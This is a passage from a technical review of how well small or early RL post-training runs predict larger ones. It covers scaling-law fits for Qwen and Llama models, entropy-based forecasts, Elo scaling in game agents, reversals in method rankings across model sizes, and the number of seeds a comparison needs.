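Predicting failure also went poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested predictions on 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training budget away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. With false alarms allowed on one in five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. A simple threshold on KL divergence did better, but 38 of the 100 failed runs had been classed as failures because of their KL divergence.

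An inaccurate forecast can still help in choosing which runs to continue if it ranks them correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replaying old sweeps, which are sets of runs that differ in a few settings, and keeping only the runs with the best predicted final results after 20% of the budget. In ten pre-training sweeps, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first gave a final loss that differed from the best run's by no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. In the RL sweeps, choosing runs by the language models' forecasts worked no better than keeping whichever runs were ahead at that point.

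## Can runs on small models predict runs on larger ones?

Extending the curve of a single run predicts results only for that model. To forecast a 70-billion-parameter model from runs on smaller ones, a researcher also needs to know how the curve's steepness and height change with model size. The published forecasts predict steepness fairly well but provide much less information about height.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems sorted from easy to hard. They trained both the base models and the "instruct" versions, which Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. They ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems from the same collection.

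### One slope for each model size

Tan and colleagues work with the test loss L, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong. Their law is

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute. On logarithmic axes, each model size gets its own straight line. E(N) sets the height of the line and k(N), which they call learning efficiency, sets how steeply it falls. The slope grows with model size towards a limit, Kmax:

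k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N)

N0 is the size at which the slope reaches half its limit. Fitting the base models from 0.5B to 32B gave a Kmax of 0.152 and an N0 of 17.4 billion. The slope is then 0.152 / (1 + 17.4/7), or 0.044, for a 7B model and 0.152 / (1 + 17.4/72), or 0.122, for a 72B model. Ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^−k, so the larger model's error rate falls much faster.

| Base model | Slope k from the fit | Cut in error rate from ten times the compute | Final pass rate |
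|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.012 | 3% | 11.6% |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72B | 0.122 | 25% | 60.7% |

The smallest models contribute little to a fit like this because their improvement is small relative to the evaluation noise. Ten times the compute lowers the 1.5B model's error rate by about 2.5 percentage points, while a single evaluation on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Most of the information about how the slope grows must therefore come from the models between 7B and 32B. The 72B model is only 2.25 times the size of the 32B model, whereas a 30B target is 20 times the size of a 1.5B proxy.

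### What the 72B forecast covered

The slope of 0.122 for the 72B model is a forecast, since the fit used no data from that model. Tan and colleagues also fitted the law to the early steps of all the runs, including the 72B one, and that fit gives a slope of 0.114. For the instruct models, both fits give 0.103. An error of 0.008 in the slope matters little, because over a hundredfold increase in compute it changes the predicted error rate by about 4%, or one and a half points at the 72B model's final level.

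Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), which sets the height of the line, and they describe their forecast as one of learning efficiency, so the test covered only the slope. Drawing a predicted line for the 72B model also requires a value of E, and the natural place to get it is the 72B run itself.

This gap would be hard to fill with a simple rule, because the final test loss falls with every increase in size but does not follow a power law in N. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the final error rates of the 14B and 32B base models predicts an error rate of 38.6% at 72B, close to the actual 39.3%. For the instruct models, the same method predicts 33.0%, but the actual rate was 38.3%. That difference of about five points is twice the improvement from 32B to 72B.

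A team could still use the law by training the large model for a short time to find the height of its line, then extending the line with the slope from the smaller models. This would save most of the compute needed for the large run, but it would not help a team that has to decide whether to train the large model at all.

Tan and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 for every fit, but this is less decisive than it sounds because much of the variation in the data comes from model size. Final test losses run from 0.93 for the 0.5B base model to 0.39 for the 72B one, and a formula with a separate E for each size captures those differences whether or not it describes the learning correctly. The final losses have a standard deviation of about 0.20, so an R² of 0.99 still allows typical errors of 0.02, or two percentage points.

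Repeated runs of the 72B base model differed by almost that much, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so straight lines still fit the results well over the range of compute that Tan and colleagues used, though not necessarily beyond it.

### Llama, and an exception at 72B

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 instruct models, from 1B to 70B. The same formula fitted, again with an R² above 0.99, but with different parameters. The parameters from the early steps of the Llama runs give the 70B model a slope of 0.077, whereas the Qwen instruct parameters would give a model of that size a slope of 0.103. A team that used the Qwen parameters would therefore expect the Llama model to learn much faster than it does.

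Llama also provides a longer extrapolation, since the next largest model below 70B has only 8 billion parameters. The law fitted to the smaller Llama models gives a slope of 0.066 at 70B, about 14% below 0.077. Repeated runs at 70B had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so some of that difference may be noise. Tan and colleagues conclude that the law is "architecture-agnostic", but both families are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They list mixture-of-experts models as untested.

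Up to 32B, the larger of two models always had the lower test loss at equal compute. The 72B model, however, was behind the 32B model early on, because the same compute lets the smaller model train on more than twice as many tokens. The 72B model's loss falls more steeply as compute increases, so it overtakes the 32B model later. When the two were compared at equal numbers of training problems, the 72B model was ahead throughout.

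In the first version of their paper, which covered models up to 14B, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) concluded that larger models are consistently more efficient in both compute and data. They also warned that the advantage might not extend indefinitely. The rule held for every pair of sizes up to 32B but needed an exception at 72B. A team choosing between a 32B and a 72B model from a short run at equal compute would pick the one that falls behind with more training.

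### Where the straight line has to bend

Under this law, each increase in compute removes only a fraction of the remaining errors, so the pass rate never exceeds 100%. But the law has no lower ceiling, and with enough compute even the 0.5B model's pass rate would approach 100%. The law can hold only over a limited range, because at very low compute it gives an impossible error rate of more than 100%.

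It is hard to predict from the data where the bend will come, because a power law with such a small slope declines slowly anyway. At a slope of 0.044, the 7B model would need about eight million times as much compute to halve its error rate, while the 72B model would need nearly 300 times as much. Nobody will train the 7B model that far, and a real ceiling could be mistaken for slow decline for a long time.

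In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try a formula with a ceiling:

L = L∞ + (N0/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D / D0(N))^β)

D is the number of training problems used so far. L∞ is the loss that no model could remove, and the next term is the loss that remains because the model is too small. N0 is a separately fitted constant here. λ(N) is the amount of loss that RL can remove, and D0(N) is the number of problems needed to remove half of that amount. The last term has the same S shape as the ScaleRL sigmoid.

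When fitted to the first 30% of each run, this formula closely matched the rest. The fits used the first 15,360 problems, and the estimated midpoints lay between about 3,600 and 5,900, so every run was well past its midpoint when the forecast began. Forecasting from one model size to another was harder. λ rose from 0.07 at 3B to 0.33 at 32B, then fell slightly to 0.31 at 72B, while D0 varied with no clear pattern. Tan and colleagues had to estimate both values from the 72B run itself to draw its curve.

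Tan and colleagues relate the two formulas by showing that k(N) can be read as an approximation to the slope of the S-shaped curve at its steepest point, near D0. If that is right, their straight lines describe the middle of that curve, and extending them would overestimate what longer training can achieve.

### Scores outside mathematics

The law describes results on held-out problems from the training collection. Scores also improved on other maths benchmarks, from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024). But scores barely improved at any model size on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, or SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

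The larger models got worse at logic puzzles as training went on, most clearly at 14B. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on maths may interfere with other kinds of reasoning. They used only 200 puzzles, so a small drop could be noise. Still, a researcher who had tested only the smallest models would have had no reason to look for a drop in the larger ones. Answers also got longer as model size increased, except at 32B.

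### Trading entropy for reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a law that leaves out compute altogether. It relates the validation score R to the model's entropy H, averaged over tokens on the training problems:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b come from fitting the formula to a run. With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.7 for b, a model scores 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.3, and 50% at zero. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, the highest score the formula allows is b − a. Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward until no entropy is left.

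They fitted the law to results from training 11 base models on maths or code. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 models, they used the first 36 training steps to predict scores over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 points for maths and 1.2 for code. At the final step, it was 0.5 points for maths and 1.9 for code.

These errors are small, but two features of the test made it easier. First, the formula has no measure of time, so it converts an entropy into a score without predicting when the model will reach that entropy. Only the ceiling can be forecast without later measurements. Second, an average of 76% of the gain across the 11 models came in the first twelfth of training. The forecast began after 36 of 236 steps, which is more than a twelfth, so most of the improvement had probably already happened.

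To extend the law across model sizes, Cui and colleagues plotted a and b for five Qwen2.5 models against the logarithm of the parameter count. Each coefficient fell close to a straight line, so a researcher could fit the lines to small models, extrapolate to get a and b for a larger one, and subtract a from b to get its ceiling. This would predict the height of the curve, which Tan and colleagues' law does not.

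However, Cui and colleagues describe this use but don't report testing it on a model left out of the fit. A ceiling that rises linearly with the logarithm of size would also eventually pass 100%. Their proposal is more ambitious than Tan and colleagues' slope forecast and has less evidence to support it.

Later work has mostly examined the link between entropy and score. In an experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), plain GRPO stopped improving after about 175 steps, when it had little entropy left, as the law predicts. But a method that kept entropy stable kept improving past that point, although the law predicts a constant score when entropy is constant.

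Cui and colleagues limit the law to runs without such interventions, and they developed two methods for exceeding its ceiling. Both restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source RL training library verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% at 7B and 6.4% at 32B. The ceiling from a plain GRPO run therefore partly reflects the training method, and the 7B result would have understated how far the 32B model could exceed it.

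It is also unclear whether falling entropy causes the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by minimising entropy, while others try to prevent its collapse. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that studies that used other models, or data the current model did not generate, found different entropy patterns.

A theoretical result gives a more specific reason for caution, because it suggests that the slope in Cui and colleagues' law could vary with the base model. Their law can be rewritten as log(b − R) = log a + H, a straight line with a slope of exactly 1. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar line for a simplified model in which training shifts probability between strategies, but with a slope of 1/κ, where κ depends on the base model's mix of strategies. On this account, Cui and colleagues' formula is the special case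 in which κ equals 1. Numerical checks with κ at 0.5, 1 and 2 gave slopes of 2.01, 0.99 and 0.49, close to the predicted 2, 1 and 0.5.

The entropy in that derivation is also defined over whole strategies, whereas training logs record it over tokens. The two can move in opposite directions, because a model that has settled on one strategy may still word it in many ways. In one example, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. Anyone who applied the law to the token entropy in that example would have predicted a falling score.

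### Agents that learn to play games

Language models of different sizes also start RL with different abilities, because each size was pre-trained separately. Researchers can avoid this problem by training game-playing agents from scratch. Hilton, Tang and Schulman began the study of scaling laws for single-agent RL in 2023, and they immediately had trouble measuring performance, because an agent's average return (its average total reward per game) need not rise smoothly with compute.

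They replaced it with "intrinsic performance", the least training compute needed to produce an equally good agent. If reaching a return of 20 takes at least 10^15 operations, every agent with that return has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. This measure helps a researcher choose the best model size for a given compute budget. It cannot predict the return from a larger budget, because it expresses performance in units of compute. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) later extrapolated their results on Starpilot, a space-shooting game, with a more flexible formula.

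Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used a different measure, the Elo rating from chess. They compared every pair of trained agents on the same held-out game instances, which each agent played separately, and the agent with the higher return won that instance. They calculated the ratings from the win rates, with a random player set at zero. They did this for Starpilot and for Craftax, a survival game with many separate achievements.

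In both games, Elo rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The fitted line for Starpilot adds 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute, enough for the better agent to win about 80% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to results from budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

| Game | Training compute (operations) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
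|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

These forecasts extend much further than a doubling of compute. At 10^19, both were about 80 points too high, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. In Craftax, the agent gained 98 points from 10^18 to 10^19, less than half of the 224 that the line predicts, which hints that the trend is flattening. The comparison is slightly unfair because Zheng and colleagues tried several model sizes at 10^18 but only the predicted best size at 10^19.

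The same method worked much worse for average return. The Starpilot line fitted the smaller runs but extrapolated poorly, and the Craftax line did not fit even the smaller runs. Elo is smoother because it depends only on which agent did better, so a sudden jump in reward cannot distort it. But a rating has no meaning outside its own league of agents, so a developer could not use an Elo forecast to find out whether a model will solve 60% of a set of problems.

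Some of this success may come from careful tuning. Before comparing model sizes, Zheng and colleagues tested a large grid of batch sizes and learning rates at small compute budgets and fitted scaling laws for the best values. At ten times the compute, the settings predicted by these laws gave a return of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in the grid. In Craftax, the returns were 63.5 and 64.8.

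Tan and colleagues, by contrast, used one learning rate and one batch size for all their models. If those settings suited some sizes better than others, the slopes reflect the choice of settings as well as the models' ability to learn. Tuning also seems to matter in pre-training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune the models rigorously, though it advises care in extrapolating the laws.

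Zheng and colleagues also forecast the best model size, which they measure by the operations spent on each frame of the game. At 10^18 operations, the forecast was 31% too high for Starpilot and 3% too high for Craftax. Even the larger error lowered performance by only about 8 Elo points, because performance changes slowly around the best size.

But the best model size did not always grow with the compute budget. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents switched skills: they first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon, which is more rewarding, and stopped fighting. A model that replaces one skill with another does not need extra capacity, so the smaller model could benefit from seeing more frames for the same compute.

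The agents' achievements are consistent with this explanation, though Zheng and colleagues call it a conjecture. They left the 10^14 budget out of their Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate because of the reversal. They could tell that the reversal was a local exception only because they had also trained at larger budgets. A team that stopped at 3 × 10^14 would have seen the best model size shrink as compute grew, and might have chosen too small a model for its large run.

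## Do methods that win at small scale still win at large scale?

Choosing between two training methods is easier than forecasting their scores, because the small runs only have to rank the methods correctly. An error that shifts both scores equally doesn't change the ranking. Even so, a method that does better in a short trial on a small model can do worse in a long training run.

### How a short trial can pick the loser

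Suppose two hypothetical methods start from a pass rate of 30% and follow the type of sigmoid curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their runs. The quick method has a midpoint of 1,500 GPU-hours, a B of 2 and a ceiling of 50%. The slow method has a midpoint of 6,000 GPU-hours, a B of 1.5 and a ceiling of 65%.

| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.2% | 32.2% |
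| 2,000 | 42.8% | 35.6% |
| 4,000 | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| 8,000 | 49.3% | 51.2% |
| 16,000 | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| 50,000 | 50.0% | 63.6% |

In a trial of 4,000 GPU-hours, the quick method would win by five points. The lead is real at that stage, so repeating the trial with new random seeds would give the same result. But the slow method overtakes the quick one at about 6,800 hours and is nearly 14 points ahead by 50,000. Comparing recent gains as well as final scores in the trial would give a reason to continue both methods, because the slow method gained 6.7 points between 2,000 and 4,000 hours while the quick one gained 4.7.

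In the ScaleRL experiments too, runs with a longer answer limit started behind and finished ahead, as did runs with larger batches. Khatri and colleagues therefore chose the option with the higher estimated ceiling wherever they could, and used efficiency to decide between options with similar ceilings.

### What moved the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments

ScaleRL was developed from a recipe close to GRPO by changing one design choice at a time on an 8-billion-parameter model, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Computing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it by a large margin. (GSPO computes one probability ratio for a whole answer, while GRPO computes one for each token.) Most other choices mainly changed how quickly the run approached its ceiling, and the three ways of normalising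 advantages gave nearly the same results.

Changes that raise the performance ceiling are harder to distinguish from changes that only speed up progress toward it than this summary suggests. The starting recipe became unstable at about the length of these trials, so its estimated ceiling of 0.52 may partly reflect the start of that instability. The error margin of 0.02 comes from repeats of the finished, stable recipe and may be too small for these early trials. PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the rollout generators as soon as they are ready, is also hard to classify. Khatri and colleagues describe it in the main text as mostly a gain in efficiency, but in an appendix as a change that also affects the ceiling.

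The loss comparison also depended on the clipping range. With the DAPO loss, increasing the upper clipping limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. GSPO performed poorly at its published clipping scale of around 10⁻⁴ but well at 4 × 10⁻³ and above, so a test at the published setting would have ranked it too low. CISPO gave about the same result at limits of 4, 5 and 8, which makes it easier to compare fairly. A short trial therefore ranks methods together with their settings, and a method that needs careful tuning can lose if it hasn't been tuned.

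### The same choices inside a full recipe

After combining the best options into the ScaleRL recipe, the team tested seven of its components. For each test, they changed one component back to its earlier version, kept the rest of the recipe the same, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Design choice | Effect of adding it to an early recipe | Effect of removing it from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit final layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling stays within 0.02 |
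| CISPO in place of the DAPO loss | Ceiling rises by a large margin | Ceiling stays within 0.02, B falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| Leaving unanimous groups out of the loss | Ceiling rises | Ceiling stays within 0.02 |
| PipelineRL | Training becomes much more efficient | Ceiling stays within 0.02 |

Switching to 32-bit precision added nine points in the early recipe and at most two in the finished one, probably because several components protect against the same fault. The GRPO and DAPO losses are sensitive to numerical errors in the probability ratio ρ. Higher precision reduces those errors, and CISPO is less sensitive to them, so a recipe that already has one of these fixes gains little from the other.

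The remaining differences were in efficiency. If two runs have the same midpoint and ceiling, the one with a B of 1.77 needs about 16% more compute than the one with a B of 2.01 to reach 90% of its total gain. That difference matters in a long training run, but it would not justify calling the DAPO loss a failure.

From the 8B results alone, a team might have dropped the precision fix as unnecessary. But Llama-4 Scout, the larger mixture-of-experts model, again did better when trained with the fix than without it. Khatri and colleagues conclude that a component that looks redundant may still provide stability elsewhere. The Scout comparison is a single pair of runs, but it agrees with the experience of the Chinese company MiniMax, which had already adopted the fix for its M1 model. The finding that 32-bit precision can help has carried over between models, though the size of the benefit has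 varied.

Laboratories rarely publish comparisons of the same methods at both small and large scale. A technical report may include curves from a smaller experimental model to justify the choice of loss or answer length, but no matching comparison for the released model. Skipping that comparison is sensible, because a full-size run of the losing option would be an expensive way to confirm a decision, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the ranking. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that experiments on proxy models cannot by themselves establish that a result holds at a larger scale, and that larger experiments are needed to find out.

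### A ranking that turned over between 1.5B and 7B

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight post-training methods across the instruct versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the runs used the same code and the same training problems, taken from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Only five methods have results at both 1.5B and 7B. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on written-out solutions. The other four learn from judgements of better and worse answers, without sampling new answers during training. They are DPO, its variants IPO and KTO, and SimPO, which drops DPO's frozen reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token.

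The ranking of the five methods nearly reversed between 1.5B and 7B, with a rank correlation of −0.9. SFT went from first to last, and SimPO went from last to first. A team that chose SFT based on the 1.5B results would have had the worst method at 7B, a transfer regret of 1.

Much of SimPO's rise, however, comes from how the benchmark extracts answers. Li reports results under both strict marking, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, and lenient marking, which takes a number from anywhere in the response.

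| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% (1st) | 76.4% (5th) | 80.3% (5th) |
| IPO | 52.2% (2nd) | 81.4% (3rd) | 83.1% (2nd) |
| KTO | 51.2% (3rd) | 80.2% (4th) | 82.5% (3rd) |
| DPO | 49.1% (4th) | 83.9% (2nd) | 85.0% (1st) |
| SimPO | 38.7% (5th) | 85.8% (1st) | 81.0% (4th) |

With lenient marking, SimPO is fourth at 7B. The gap between the best and worst methods halves from 9.4 points to 4.7, and the rank correlation with the 1.5B order rises to −0.3. SFT still falls from first to last, so formatting does not explain the whole reversal. Lenient marking also makes mistakes. For example, a program that takes the last number in a response will mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes another number after it, which could be why SimPO scores lower under the lenient rule.

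The 3B results show how badly strict marking can mislead. Before any training, the 3B model scored 10.69% with strict marking and 62.9% with lenient marking. SFT raised the strict score to about 18%, which looks like a modest success, but it lowered the lenient score by nearly 19 points, to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO also left the lenient score well below its starting point. Li attributes the jump of more than 50 points from 3B to 7B to model scale, but part of it comes from a change in formatting. Between the two sizes, the SFT score rose 58 points with strict marking but only 36 with lenient marking.

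Li also changed the training technique at 7B, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The smaller models in the main comparison had all their weights trained. To check whether this difference caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. LoRA is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test does not rule it out, because format errors dominated the 3B scores and no 7B run trained all the weights. SFT raised the strict score by only 0.6 points at 7B, possibly because the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁶ for every method and size, was too low to change the model much.

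Another weakness is the small number of runs. Li found that the software ignored the random seed when ordering the training data, so runs meant as repeats were exact copies. After fixing the bug, Li reran the five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and their ranking stayed the same. At 3B, DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another, a gap as large as the average difference between DPO and SFT. The 7B results predate the fix, so there is effectively only one run per method at that size.

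The study has less evidence on RL. Li's main RL method, a form of GRPO called SGRPO, scored slightly below the best preference methods at 0.5B but above every other method at 1.5B, with 58.0%. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solved enough problems to learn from its own answers. The study has no RL runs at 3B or 7B, because RL at those sizes needs two GPUs, so it doesn't show whether SGRPO would have kept its lead.

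In Li's runs, the CISPO loss collapsed to 0.15% at 0.5B and 5.23% at 1.5B, and the GSPO loss trailed SGRPO by 18 points at 1.5B. Yet both losses beat a GRPO-style loss in the ScaleRL trials at 8B. For CISPO, this may not be another reversal with scale, because Li's tighter clipping could cause the failure at any model size. Li clipped the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, which affected 73 to 85% of the updates, while Khatri and colleagues set the upper limit at 4 or more.

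SFT's fall relative to the preference methods is still the best-supported result. It supports Li's advice to test methods at the model size where they will be used, at least for this kind of training. SimPO's rise to first place is much weaker evidence.

### Rankings of pre-training data

Pre-training allows a cleaner test of the same question, because small runs take little enough compute to repeat many times. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* tests whether training datasets rank in the same order on small models as on larger ones. The paper reports that data teams at leading AI companies routinely use small models to compare datasets. The researchers built 23 data recipes that differed in their mix of sources, quality filters and removal of duplicates, and completed more than 20,000 training runs on models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

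They tuned the larger target models separately for each recipe, because a company that adopts a recipe will tune its large model's settings to suit it. They then checked whether the proxy model had ranked the recipes by their best achievable results, which is a demanding standard because the proxy trains on every recipe with the same settings.

Small proxy models are usually trained at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. At those rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75. At much smaller rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures, even though the proxies themselves were worse models. The paper recommends a rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, or roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

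A single training step shows why this might happen. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the validation data, and H the matrix that describes how the validation loss curves. One step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (v · g) + (η² / 2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how well training on the dataset moves the model towards lower validation loss. The second is a penalty for overshooting on a curved loss surface, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. As an invented example, suppose dataset P has v · g = 1.0 and gᵀHg = 40, while dataset Q has v · g = 0.8 and gᵀHg = 10. The table gives the reduction in loss from one step.

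| Learning rate | Dataset P | Dataset Q | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.00080 | P |
| 0.02 | 0.0120 | 0.0140 | Q |

At the small learning rate, only the direction matters, so P wins. At the larger one, the harm from P's overshoot outweighs the benefit of its better direction, although P might still be the better dataset once the learning rate is tuned for it. The same reversal appeared in real runs on a 125-million-parameter model. The public web dataset DCLM beat a more strictly deduplicated version at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one. A practitioner might reasonably choose either rate.

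The paper also proves that, for random-feature models, a simplified type of network, a small enough learning rate preserves the order of two datasets once the network is wide enough. For real language models, the evidence is experimental and stops at 1 billion parameters. A proxy can also be too small. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources, found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between 30-million-parameter proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets, but only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies.

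A tiny learning rate probably would not work as well for comparing RL methods. The pre-training runs used each text once, whereas RL runs reuse the same problems many times, and the paper lists repeated data as an open problem. An RL run with a tiny learning rate would also take much longer to reach the instabilities that separated good recipes from bad ones in the ScaleRL trials. The explanation for why rankings reverse applies to RL better than the tiny learning rate does. If each option has its own best settings, comparing them at one shared setting can reverse their order even at a single model size.

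### Are elaborate recipes for 1.5B models necessary?

During 2025, researchers who trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with RL added more and more techniques to keep their runs improving. They split training into as many as nine stages, changed the maximum answer length between stages, penalised long answers, and periodically replaced the reference model. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple recipe would work. They used GRPO in a single stage with fixed settings and kept only one refinement, DAPO's higher upper clipping limit. They applied the same settings to two 1.5B models that had already learned to reason from larger models' solutions.

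| Starting model | Recipe | Average on nine maths benchmarks | Estimated tokens used (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 54.9% | 140 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-V2, nine stages | 53.1% | 280 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | JustRL | 64.3% | 110 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | QuestA, with partial solutions as hints | 63.8% | 260 |

JustRL's plain recipe did as well as the elaborate ones with about half the compute. The token counts for the elaborate recipes are rough estimates, based on the assumption that those recipes discarded half of their rollouts. Each JustRL result also comes from a single run, so its half-point lead over QuestA is weak evidence that it performs better. Even a tie would favor JustRL, though, because it is simpler and uses less compute.

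He and colleagues then added two common techniques to the recipe on the DeepSeek model. A penalty on very long answers, taken from DAPO, lowered the final score on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%. Adding a more forgiving answer checker as well lowered it to 45%. Entropy settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in both modified runs, versus 1.2 to 1.4 in the plain run, which suggests the model had stopped exploring. The scores separated only after about 2,000 steps, so a 1,000-step test of the penalty would have shown no harm.

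The length penalty had helped in DAPO's experiments, which started from a 32-billion-parameter base model that had not yet learned to write long solutions. In the leave-one-out tests on ScaleRL, replacing forced interruptions with a length penalty made almost no difference to the ceiling. The same technique therefore helped in one project, had almost no effect in another and did harm in the third. Model size may explain these differences, but the starting models and the rest of each recipe also varied.

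He and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics at 1.5B parameters and don't claim that plain recipes win at larger sizes. Their results do cast doubt on the evidence for some of the extra techniques. A technique that stabilizes one recipe may be fixing a fault that another recipe doesn't have, in which case it won't help the other recipe at any model size.

### How many runs does a ranking need?

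Some rankings fail to carry over because they were only ever seed noise. *What Broke & Why* gives the standard formula for how many runs of each method a comparison needs:

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between two methods and σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. With n runs of each method, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the book's own runs, σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Few RL papers use close to that many runs.

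Other groups found much less noise. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports RL runs on programming problems with three seeds at each of two model sizes. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and below 0.5 at 32B, and the settings ranked in the same order for every seed. With a σ of 1 point, the formula gives only four runs per method to detect a 2-point difference. This is a slight underestimate, because σ is itself uncertain with so few runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical RL runs of an 8B agent differed by 1.6 points on benchmarks similar to the training tasks and 2.0 points on others. The main gains in that work were larger, including 5.4 points on a test of fixing real software bugs.

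Fine-tuning without RL can be noisy too. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated one fine-tuning run several times, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the test's sampling error. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their experiments to resolve. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise in each set-up, because a figure borrowed from another project could be wrong by a factor of ten.

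Part of the noise comes from the size of the test set. *SD-Search* (2026) reports five runs each of several methods for training a 3B model to answer questions with a search engine. The standard deviation across runs was 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125. A larger test set reduces this noise without any extra training.

Noise is a bigger problem when a researcher tries many methods and keeps the best. Suppose twenty methods are equally good, each gets one run, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top scorer will be 3.7 points above its true level. When the researcher tries it on a larger model, its lead will vanish, and scale will seem to have changed the ranking.

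Too few runs can also hide a real difference. Li compared DPO with 19 alternative loss functions at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds each. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of comparisons, and Li concludes that practitioners can safely use DPO. Li also states that five seeds are enough to detect a 1-point difference. But the five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with that much variation, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 80 runs of each variant. With five, a variant would need a true advantage of about 4 points to have a good chance of being detected, and more after the correction. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points above DPO. The experiment is good evidence that SimPO was worse than DPO at this size, since it trailed by 11.5 points, but several of the other variants could be two or three points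 better than DPO and go undetected.

Which method wins can also depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that changes how credit is shared among correct solutions. It tests both on competition problems, using a 7B model and three seeds.

| Seed | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | pass@1, GRPO | pass@256, Cue-GRPO | pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
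| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

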